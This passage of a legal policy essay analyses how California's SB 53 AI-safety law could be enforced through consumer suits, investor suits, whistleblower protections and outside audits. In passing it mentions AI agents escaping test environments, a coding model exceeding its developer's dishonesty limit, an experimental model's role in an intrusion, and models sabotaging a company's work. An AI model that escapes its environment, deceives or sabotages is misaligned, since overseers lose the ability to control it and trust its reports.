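A different plaintiff might use the "unlawful" branch to enforce SB 53 itself. The Act's penalty clause appears to prevent this because it allows a suit "only by the Attorney General", but another clause provides that the Act's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. The two clauses are compatible if the first reserves for the state only the $1 million penalty, which a private UCL plaintiff could not collect in any case, and the second preserves suits under the UCL.

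The case law mostly supports that reading. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors. The criminal law against such sales gave private parties no right to sue, but the California Supreme Court let the UCL claim proceed. Since Proposition 64, that plaintiff would also have to show a loss. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers relied on a federal banking law whose private right of action Congress had deliberately removed. The court allowed that claim too, partly because Congress had left room for consistent state laws.

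In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), decided on the same day as *Rose*, the court confirmed that a plaintiff cannot escape a bar on private suits by relabeling the same claim under the UCL. The bar in that case came from a 1988 ruling that private parties could not sue insurers under a particular statute on unfair claims handling. The plaintiff could still sue her insurer for false advertising, because that was unlawful for independent reasons.

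California's Legislature has also expressly blocked borrowing in another law. Its 2018 consumer privacy law states that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no such provision. A court would therefore probably let a plaintiff with a real loss borrow SB 53, although no appellate court has decided the question yet.

Borrowing SB 53 would add less than it seems when the complaint is about a false statement. The plaintiff would have to prove a breach of SB 53, which has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The UCL's own "fraudulent" branch has no such exception. SB 53 would be more useful against a developer that ignored its framework or never published one, if the plaintiff could connect the breach to a loss.

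### A narrower suit over a false safety statement

Suppose a software company pays $120,000 a year for a model after reading in its system card that outside testers failed to make it leak customers' data. The developer never commissioned those tests. The buyer can show that without that claim it would have chosen a rival's model for $90,000. It has a good case under *Kwikset* because it relied on a specific false claim and overpaid by $30,000. It could seek restitution and an order to correct the system card.

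Developers are making more promises that could lead to such a case. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on September 29 that asks companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timetable or sanction. A signatory that falsely told customers it had commissioned a check could face a UCL suit, even though the accord itself is unenforceable.

Statements about catastrophic risk are much harder to challenge in this way. Few people choose a coding assistant because its developer has assessed whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer fabricated that assessment, customers still got the coding help they paid for, and the people in danger may never have bought anything. The UCL's test therefore works best for claims that affect a purchase, but SB 53 mainly addresses dangers to people other than the buyer.

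A watchdog group could try to sue instead. Following the *Aetna* case, it could argue that it had to spend staff time warning the public that a system card was wrong, but it could not count the cost of preparing its suit. Courts also generally require UCL plaintiffs who complain of misrepresentation to show that they relied on it, and a group that buys a subscription because it already suspects a lie has not been misled.

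Customers together could claim large sums. If a million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a false claim inflated the price by 5 percent, restitution for one year would be $12 million, far more than SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. A developer can limit these claims by making customers agree to individual arbitration, which blocks class actions. But customers could still seek an injunction that protects the public, because the California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a contract may not take away that right.

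The plaintiff still needs a reason to think the statement is false. California's rules help a little, because a plaintiff can request documents ten days after serving a suit, unless the judge postpones this. But a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation. In the example, the software company would probably need a tip from an employee or from the testers who were supposedly involved.

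### Suits by investors

Investors have stronger remedies than customers, and two of the five developers in the nonprofits' case went public in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google's parent company and Meta have been publicly traded for years.

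A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers who can trace their shares to that filing may sue if it contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the law required. They do not have to prove that the company knew. Rule 10b-5, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, also covers statements outside the filing, such as blog posts, interviews and system cards, and shares that no exchange lists. But plaintiffs must prove that the company deceived investors knowingly or recklessly, and that the deception caused their loss.

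The sums are far larger than SB 53's. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed just above $97 on the first day. If, hypothetically, its registration statement had falsely described a safety test and the shares fell to $60 when this came out, an investor who had paid either $83 or $97 could claim at most $23 a share, because Section 11 measures the loss from no higher than the offering price. If that applied to the full $81.3 billion, the total would be about $22.5 billion. With the 5 percent chance of detection in the earlier example, the expected cost of the lie would be $1.1 billion instead of $50,000. Actual payments would be far lower, because companies can show that part of a fall had other causes and most such cases settle for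 a small fraction of the claimed loss. But even 1 percent of the $1.1 billion would be more than fifty times the $200,000 cost of the round of testing.

Warnings to investors give a company a good deal of protection. Tangermann notes that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the nonprofits quote another passage in which the company doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident. Someone who bought shares after reading these warnings would struggle to claim they didn't know about the danger.

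A warning can still mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed the data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the shareholders' suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. On the same reasoning, a listed developer would be taking a serious legal risk if it warned that its agents "could" escape a test environment while concealing that they had done so dozens of times. Anthropic published an account of its models' unintended actions in October, before its shares were on sale, so investors would find it hard to argue that it had hidden those incidents.

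Investors do not appear to have brought a case like this over a frontier developer's safety statements yet. The closest precedents involve cars. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders who accused the company of overstating how safe and effective its self-driving technology was. Many suits about AI instead allege that a company exaggerated what its AI could do or how much AI it used.

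Investor suits have two weaknesses as a way to police safety claims. Federal law generally stops plaintiffs from obtaining internal documents until a judge has refused to dismiss the case, so their lawyers rely heavily on former employees. Courts also measure harm in these suits by the share price. If a developer lied about a danger to the public and investors did not care, the price would not fall and investors would have no loss to recover.

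### The case for and against a citizen-suit clause

Plaintiffs would not have to show that they lost money if a legislature let any person enforce the disclosure duties directly, as Congress did for some of the duties in EPCRA. California could go further than Congress, because the federal standing rule that ended the suit in *Steel Co.* does not bind its courts. A clause added to SB 53 could let a group sue over a late report even after the developer had filed it.

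The main argument for such a clause is that officials may not act. New York City's consumer department relied on complaints to enforce its hiring-algorithm law and received few, and New York State's AI office has only begun to hire. California's attorney general has a larger staff and is plainly willing to sue OpenAI, but nobody outside that office knows what happened to the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. A later attorney general might be less interested or might depend on the industry's support.

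A citizen-suit clause would help most with complaints like that one. With a right to sue, the Midas Project could have argued its reading of OpenAI's framework before a judge and then asked for the company's internal drafts. Such a clause is a good remedy when officials are unwilling to act, but it does little about a breach that neither officials nor citizens know about.

Opponents can point to the UCL's own history. In the early 2000s the Trevor Law Group, a Beverly Hills law firm, sued large numbers of car repair shops and restaurants, often over minor violations that a state agency had already recorded, and pressed them to settle. The scandal helped persuade voters to pass Proposition 64. There are only a few frontier developers, and they are much harder to pressure than a family restaurant, but they also have more to protect. A developer that expects to spend $5 million on lawyers and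 hand over sensitive test results might rationally pay $1 million to end a suit it was almost sure to win.

Lawmakers can limit this pressure in how they draft the clause, as Congress did in EPCRA by requiring a notice period and sending penalties to the Treasury. California's Private Attorneys General Act lets workers sue for penalties that the state could have sought over labor violations. In 2024 the Legislature raised the workers' share of those penalties from 25 to 35 percent and capped the total for employers that had taken reasonable steps to comply. A similar cap in an AI law would reward a developer that had checked its own reports before anyone complained.

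It is harder to design a law that keeps developers from being vague to protect themselves. Letting anyone sue would give developers even more reason to promise less. The nonprofits' complaint will not reassure them, since so much of it comes from warnings by developers' own executives. Securities law counters this tendency by making a company liable for omitting required facts as well as for stating false ones. A citizen-suit clause could do something similar if the AI law first specified what every report must contain, such as which tests were run, who ran them and on which version of the model. A developer could then expect to be sued for leaving those facts out, and would gain less by being vague.

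## Whistleblower law and the engineer who sued xAI

On June 9, 2026, an engineer named Devin Kim sued his former employer, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, in Santa Clara County Superior Court. Kim alleges that xAI fired him for warning its leaders that their chatbot, Grok, was unsafe. Whether employees speak up depends partly on how well the law protects them, and California's protections were weaker when Kim lost his job than they are now.

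### Kim's allegations

Kim joined xAI in 2024 as an early hire in post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes the behavior of a model already trained on its main body of data. He later led post-training tooling and research infrastructure, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). The nonprofit announced his appointment as president a week before he sued.

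Kim says he raised the risks of discrimination, misinformation and help with dangerous weapons, according to the Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he took his complaints to his supervisors. He does not claim to have gone to a regulator or a journalist. He blames one supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba ignored those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted, according to the summary of the complaint in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

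Kim planned to present his safety findings to xAI's leaders in the week of September 15, 2025. Ba met him before the presentation and fired him without a clear explanation, according to the complaint as described in eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). Kim also alleges that Ba tried to avoid safety testing that European law required for Grok Code 1. This is apparently the coding model whose dishonesty rate exceeded the limit in xAI's own framework. An insider might know who decided to release it anyway, and why.

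Kim accuses xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, of retaliation and wrongful discharge. He wants compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the companies acted unlawfully. Neither company immediately responded to reporters, and eWeek noted in June that no court had tested the claims. The timing of the dismissal helps Kim's case, but it does not prove Ba's reason for dismissing him. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned share sale, when bad publicity could do the company the most harm.

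### The law that applied in September 2025

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, about two weeks after Kim's dismissal, so Kim has to rely on older law. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers from retaliating against employees who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law, but does not have to be right. The courts have also developed a separate claim, wrongful discharge, for dismissals that violate a public policy based on a statute or constitution. This claim can lead to punitive damages.

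The California Legislature's digest at the head of SB 53 describes section 1102.5 as protecting the disclosure of information about a violation of law. Apart from unsafe working conditions, the section does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no rule. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by the employment law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, overstates the protection by extending it to reports of threats to public health or safety.

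This probably explains how Kim framed his complaint. He alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". In September 2025 California had no law requiring an AI developer to publish a safety framework or follow it, so he could not cite a breach of one. xAI can argue that predicting future lawbreaking does not count as disclosing a violation. Kim's allegation about discrimination is stronger, because state and federal law already prohibited it. His allegation about European testing may help him less than it seems to, because section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal, state and local rules and does not mention foreign ones.

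Section 1102.6 does help the engineer with proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022) that this test applies to claims under section 1102.5.

Another risk for whistleblowers is private arbitration, which many employment contracts require. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let eight former SpaceX employees keep their case in open court, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. They had complained about Musk's sexually charged posts, and federal law exempts sexual harassment disputes from forced arbitration. But it has no similar exemption for disputes over AI safety. If Kim's contract has an arbitration clause and a court enforces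 it, the public may never see his evidence about Grok.

### What SB 53 added

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. They protect covered employees, who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground is the more important addition because it covers dangerous activities that break no law. It also reaches further than the disclosure duties in one respect, since it applies to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, including those below the 10^26 threshold.

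A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers send that office their incident reports. An employee who tells the office about a breach of the law can instead rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency. An employee reporting a danger that breaks no law would do better to use the Attorney General's hotline.

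Each large frontier developer must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. A good-faith belief is enough for a report made this way. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone accused in the report. If Kim's account is right, a channel like this could have carried his findings past Ba to the people he was due to address. Anonymity may not last long in a small team, though, because if only four people ran a test, a report describing how it went wrong likely came from one of them.

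An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and can use the same shift in the burden of proof as Kim. A judge can order temporary relief if the employee shows reasonable cause. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence, and need not wait for the developer to appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

Much of this repeats protections that California employees already had. Sections 1102.5 and 1102.62 provided for legal fees and nearly identical temporary orders. SB 53's main additions are protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, an anonymous reporting channel, a ban on certain contracts, and a duty to tell covered employees about their rights. The Act's civil penalties of up to $1 million do not apply to retaliation, so the main legal risk for a developer that fires a whistleblower is a lawsuit by the whistleblower.

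### Two employees who find the same false statement

Suppose Ana tests whether her company's models could help someone make a biological weapon, and Ben maintains the database that stores the results. The company publishes a system card reporting no dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts, but Ana and Ben both know that the database contains 14.

Ana is a covered employee and can report the false statement to the Attorney General under SB 53. Ben works on databases, so he probably is not covered. But section 1102.5 protects him when he reports the false statement, because the statement violates SB 53, a state law. SB 53 created new duties for developers, so every employee now has more violations to report. Before 2026, Ben would have needed to find another law that the system card violated.

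Now suppose the company reports all 14 answers accurately and releases the model, and nothing in its framework forbids the release. Ana and Ben both believe the model could help someone kill thousands of people. Ana can still report the danger, but Ben has no violation to report.

| Report | Law protecting Ana | Law protecting Ben |
|---|---|---|
| False system card, to the Attorney General | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 |
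| False system card, to the Office of Emergency Services | Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 |
| Catastrophic danger that breaks no law, to the Attorney General | SB 53 | None of these |
| Either one, to a newspaper | None of these | None of these |

Kim's job looks more like Ben's. Even if SB 53 had been in force, xAI could have argued that a manager of research tools was not responsible for assessing catastrophic risk, and Kim could have pointed in reply to the safety presentation he was about to give. The definition fits companies with a well-staffed safety team better than companies where an engineer takes up safety because nobody else has. The second kind of company probably needs whistleblowers more.

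### The argument over who should be protected

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the law's narrow definition of who is protected and blames late amendments. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. In Winshell's reading, the expert group Newsom then appointed also recommended protecting contractors. Federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, and California's health care law also protects patients.

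Leaving out contractors creates a serious gap in a disclosure law. Developers hire outside specialists to attack their models before release, and these specialists see the results that the system card later summarizes. Section 1102.5 protects employees, so it does little for independent contractors. A developer could decline to renew the contract of a tester who complained.

Two of Winshell's criticisms go further than the statute supports. SB 53 lets a covered employee report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, though Winshell says it protects nobody until harm has occurred. The law also says that a fall in the value of shares does not count as loss of property. In context, this clause stops a developer's falling share price from counting toward the $1 billion of damage that makes an event a catastrophe, whereas Winshell takes it to limit what a whistleblower can recover.

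State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, defended SB 53 as a balanced, "light touch" measure. It expressly preserves the general law, section 1102.5, for employees outside the covered class who report violations of the Act. That answers the critics for Ben's first report, but not for his second report or for contractors. An employee on the edge of the definition also has to guess, before speaking, whether a court will find them covered.

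A better argument for some limit on the right to report lawful dangers is that many people at frontier developers sincerely believe the whole industry is endangering humanity. If all of them could claim legal protection for that opinion, a company might find it hard to dismiss anyone who objected to its next model. But the requirement of a "specific and substantial" danger already excludes such a general belief, so the Legislature could have relied on it and protected a wider group.

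New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, but Winshell notes that section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 also covers former employees and many independent contractors. In New York, Ben could report the danger with legal protection even though it broke no law, and so could an outside tester.

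### Contracts that kept staff quiet

Protection from dismissal does little for people who have already left, and some of the best-informed critics of AI companies are former employees. Until 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' equity to keep them quiet. William Saunders, a former member of its safety staff, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that people who left lost all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. They also had to keep the agreement secret.

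The journalist Kelsey Piper had exposed the practice in Vox in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the article, Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the term and released most former employees from their promises. The threat had worked without being carried out, because people who signed could not know that OpenAI wouldn't take back their shares.

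In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, about other OpenAI agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators and to give up any reward for doing so. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding reports to the agency. A month earlier, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that kept staff silent about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and an independent expert body, and to accept public disclosure when other channels had failed.

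SB 53 grants part of this. A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting to the listed recipients, or make one that prevents a report protected by section 1102.5. An agreement that threatened Ana's shares if she went to the Attorney General would almost certainly violate this ban. Winshell objects that the Act does not mention the loss of equity, but a judge could treat the cancellation of shares after a protected report as retaliation. The ban does not cover a promise not to criticize the company in public, because SB 53 does not protect public criticism. It is unclear how far the ban helps former employees, because the Act defines a covered employee as "an employee" with certain responsibilities and does not mention former ones.

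Some companies have gone beyond the law in their own policies. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. That month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These commitments are useful, but companies can withdraw them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

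### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would close most of the gaps in California's law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to break any law or threaten 50 lives. The protection would extend to reports made to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and people inside the company with authority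 over the whistleblower or the power to investigate. As in California, it would not cover reports to the press. Ben could report the lawful danger under this bill, and Kim's complaints to Ba would fit it much better than they fit section 1102.5.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US Department of Labor. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses and legal fees. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work could claim $1.2 million in back pay. Workers could not waive these rights by contract, and an arbitration clause signed before the dispute would not bind them.

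As of December 2026, the bill is still a proposal, and like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire with the current Congress in January unless it becomes law first. Support from both parties should help if its sponsors reintroduce it. Until Congress acts, workers in most states depend on general employment law. Those who know of breaches of European rules can also use the EU's reporting channel.

The bill is broad, but it only protects whistleblowers against retaliation. Compensation for what the employer took away would usually come years later, and someone whose report exposed a serious lie but who kept their job would get nothing.

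### How often insiders expose wrongdoing

The best-known evidence on this comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, the news media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. No single group exposed most of the frauds, but employees exposed more than either auditors or the SEC, whose job was to find them.

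Among employees whose names became known, 82 percent said that after speaking up they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their responsibilities change significantly. The figure comes from the whistleblowers' own accounts and leaves out those who stayed anonymous, so it may overstate how often this happens. Even so, the risk is high enough to explain why a sensible employee might keep quiet.

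Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. The government is a major buyer of health care, so employees in that industry can often use the law. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds in the sample, compared with 14 percent in industries where such rewards were generally unavailable. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, and some of those differences could also have contributed to the gap. Dyck and colleagues checked the common objection that rewards attract baseless claims and found no sign of more frivolous suits in health care.

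Later studies used better comparisons. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims Act led to more suits, longer government investigations and a larger share of suits that settled. If the extra suits had been mostly worthless, that share should have fallen.

In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) examined whether rewards also prevent fraud. Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Some companies already faced similar rewards under state laws, so the new program changed less for them. Using those companies for comparison, Berger and Lee estimated that the program cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by roughly 12 to 22 percent among newly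 exposed companies.

Lowering the personal risk of reporting also encourages whistleblowing, even without a reward. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used differences in unemployment insurance between states and over time. Workers filed more workplace safety complaints where benefits became more generous, making job loss less harmful. This study's subject is the closest of these to AI safety, although a missing guardrail on a machine is easier to recognize than a misleading capability test.

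*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only about one corporate fraud in three comes to light in normal times. The estimate is based on the extra fraud that surfaced among Arthur Andersen's clients after the accounting firm collapsed in 2002 and they had to hire new auditors, who had every reason to look closely. Those clients were listed companies with yearly audits. Outside Illinois, the state AI laws require no audit, so the chance of catching a false safety statement is probably lower.

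The health care figures allow a rough estimate of how rewards might change that chance. Without rewards, employees expose 14 of every 100 frauds that come to light, and others expose 86. If rewards raise the employees' share to 41 percent while others still expose 86, employees must be exposing about 60. That is roughly four times as many as before, and it raises the total by almost half.

In the example of the developer that lies about a $200,000 round of testing, the chance of a penalty was 5 percent. If employees detected as small a share of these lies as they do of fraud in ordinary industries, rewards would raise that chance to about 7 percent, still far too low to deter the lie. But only employees are well placed to discover that a developer never ran a test. If every case depended on an insider, rewards that quadrupled insiders' contribution would raise the chance to about 21 percent,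 just above the 20 percent at which a $1 million penalty starts to deter. This estimate extrapolates far from evidence on hospitals and drug companies, and it assumes rewards large enough to matter to AI researchers.

### Staff with valuable shares

SB 53 pays whistleblowers nothing, and a share of its penalties would be small beside what many employees own. An employee considers the chance q of losing unvested shares worth L, and the chance s that a report leads to a penalty F, of which the employee receives a fraction w. Leaving conscience and career aside, reporting pays when

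s × w × F > q × L

Suppose Ana has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 40 percent chance she will lose them if she reports. Her expected loss is $800,000. If the state has a 25 percent chance of winning a $1 million penalty and would pay her 30 percent of it, her expected reward is $75,000. For her to break even, the penalty would have to be nearly $10.7 million, slightly more than the $10 million maximum that legislators removed from SB 53.

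The SEC's program could pay much more. If a developer deceived investors about its safety testing and the SEC collected $100 million, Ana would receive at least $10 million. At the same 25 percent chance of success, that award is worth $2.5 million to her, three times what she risks. But her tip, like an investor suit, would have to concern a lie that mattered to investors.

Owning shares can also discourage employees from reporting problems, even when the employer makes no threat. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while misreporting their finances, and that the misreporting companies that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. This does not prove that managers were buying silence, since companies with inflated results may grant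 options for other reasons. AI developers also have ordinary reasons for paying much of their staff's compensation in shares, but an employee whose savings depend on the share price still has a reason to hope that a doubtful test result was a mistake.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, avoided this conflict by resigning in 2026 after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His resignation post, in which he warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, drew more than 115 million views.

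The sacrifice made Coxon more believable, but his post did not expose a violation. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what competitive pressure might lead to later. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects a public warning of that kind. He could give it because he had left and was willing to accept the loss. Four months is also a short time to learn where a company's published claims are wrong.

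People who have stayed for years know more, and at least some of their shares have usually vested. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had done so after long careers, presumably once their stock had vested. Employees can afford to resign more easily if they hold vested shares that the company cannot cancel, while unvested shares give them a reason to stay and say nothing. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its longer-serving staff a way to sell their shares, once any restrictions on selling end. Newer staff, who may be running the current tests, will still have much of their pay at stake.

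## Audits and access powers in Illinois, California and the European Union

An outsider with the right to read a developer's test logs can discover that its system card is false even if no employee speaks up. Illinois will give an independent auditor that right in 2028. A bill introduced in California on December 7, 2026 would go further and place evaluators inside the largest developers. The European Union has given a public regulator the power to demand documents and to test models itself.

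### Who could check which claims

Audits are most useful for the claims that are hardest for outsiders to check. The table sorts six claims by the evidence that would settle them. The first five come from the disputes over xAI's safety framework, GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who can check it now |
|---|---|---|
| xAI will not release a model that is dishonest more than half the time on the MASK test | xAI's framework and its report on the next model | Any reader |
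| xAI's new coding model scored 71.9 percent on that test | A new run of the test on the released model | A researcher with access to the model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests | OpenAI's test logs and the version it tested | OpenAI, or an attorney general with a subpoena |
| OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months | The monitoring records | The same |
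| The experimental model in the July intrusion was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release | Internal plans and messages | The same |
| A developer protects the weights of its unreleased models from thieves | Access records, security settings and a simulated attack | The developer and any security firm it hires |

Readers could catch xAI because it published a score worse than its own limit, and no company would invent such a score. If xAI had published 49 percent, the documents would have been consistent, and only someone who reran the test could have questioned the figure. Even then, xAI could have replied that it had tested a different version.

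The last four claims depend on records that only the company holds. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), gives two reasons to expect more claims of this kind. Developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, and they may publish less about weapons risks and safeguards because criminals also read system cards.

Some claims would remain open even with full access, such as whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had no robust test.

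### What developers publish and what evaluators see

In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas", including safety practices and testing before release. That December, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their data, computing, models and risks. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any one company became more secretive. The index also doesn't measure whether the disclosures are true, and it predates the duties in SB 53.

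Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. Few could examine a model's internal workings. Developers usually granted deeper access under confidential contracts, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Companies often updated their systems without giving evaluators access again.

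These limits make a favorable result less reassuring. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that evaluators often get little information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous.

Some examples were better. The British and American government institutes found problems before release, which developers then fixed. In a few cases, the institutes saw a model's written reasoning or a company's internal documents. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

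Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance. They place METR's review on the lowest level, which they regard as the best current practice. A second-level audit would examine the whole company and rely less on what its managers say. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The proposal treats the top two levels as not yet feasible. Several of its many contributors work for organizations that assess AI models and would gain from mandatory audits, although they also acknowledge that their field can't yet detect determined deception.

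### What the Illinois auditor has to find out

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. A company that first qualifies later has 90 days before the duty applies.

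The auditor examines compliance only with section 10 of the law, which contains the main disclosure duties and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every critical safety incident, though the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

Section 10 does not require the auditor to assess whether the safeguards work. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that every public model will have a filter against requests for help with biological weapons. The auditor can confirm that the filter was running and that staff tested it when the framework required, but the developer might still pass if the filter stopped only half of the dangerous requests.

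In two cases, the auditor could have grounds to examine whether the filter works. If the developer promised in its framework that the filter would stop 95 percent of such requests and it stops only half, the developer has broken its promise. If the developer has told the public that the filter is highly effective, the auditor must consider whether that statement was materially misleading. Both cases depend on the developer having made a specific claim. A company with a vague framework will have an easier audit, so the Illinois audit requirement adds to the incentive to promise less.

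The FRONTIER Act, which Congress is considering, would have outside experts judge whether a company's framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). That is a harder question than the Illinois auditor faces, because the experts need a view on how much risk is acceptable, while the Illinois auditor mostly has to compare a document with what happened.

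Auditors can catch false statements, though, by comparing them with the developer's records. In the earlier example, a developer skips a $200,000 round of outside testing and publishes a report saying it took place. An auditor can ask for the contract, the invoice and the results. The chance of a penalty, which was 5 percent when detection depended on an insider, would then depend on how many releases the auditor examines.

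Suppose the developer has 12 releases a year and lies about one. The auditor examines the records for four of them, and has an 80 percent chance of spotting the lie if that release is among the four. The attorney general then wins a penalty in 80 percent of the cases the auditor finds. The chance of a penalty is therefore about 21 percent, just enough for a $1 million penalty to deter the lie. If the auditor examined all 12 releases, the chance would be 64 percent. These rates are guesses, but the example shows that the size of the auditor's sample can matter as much as the size of the penalty.

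### Access, independence and publication

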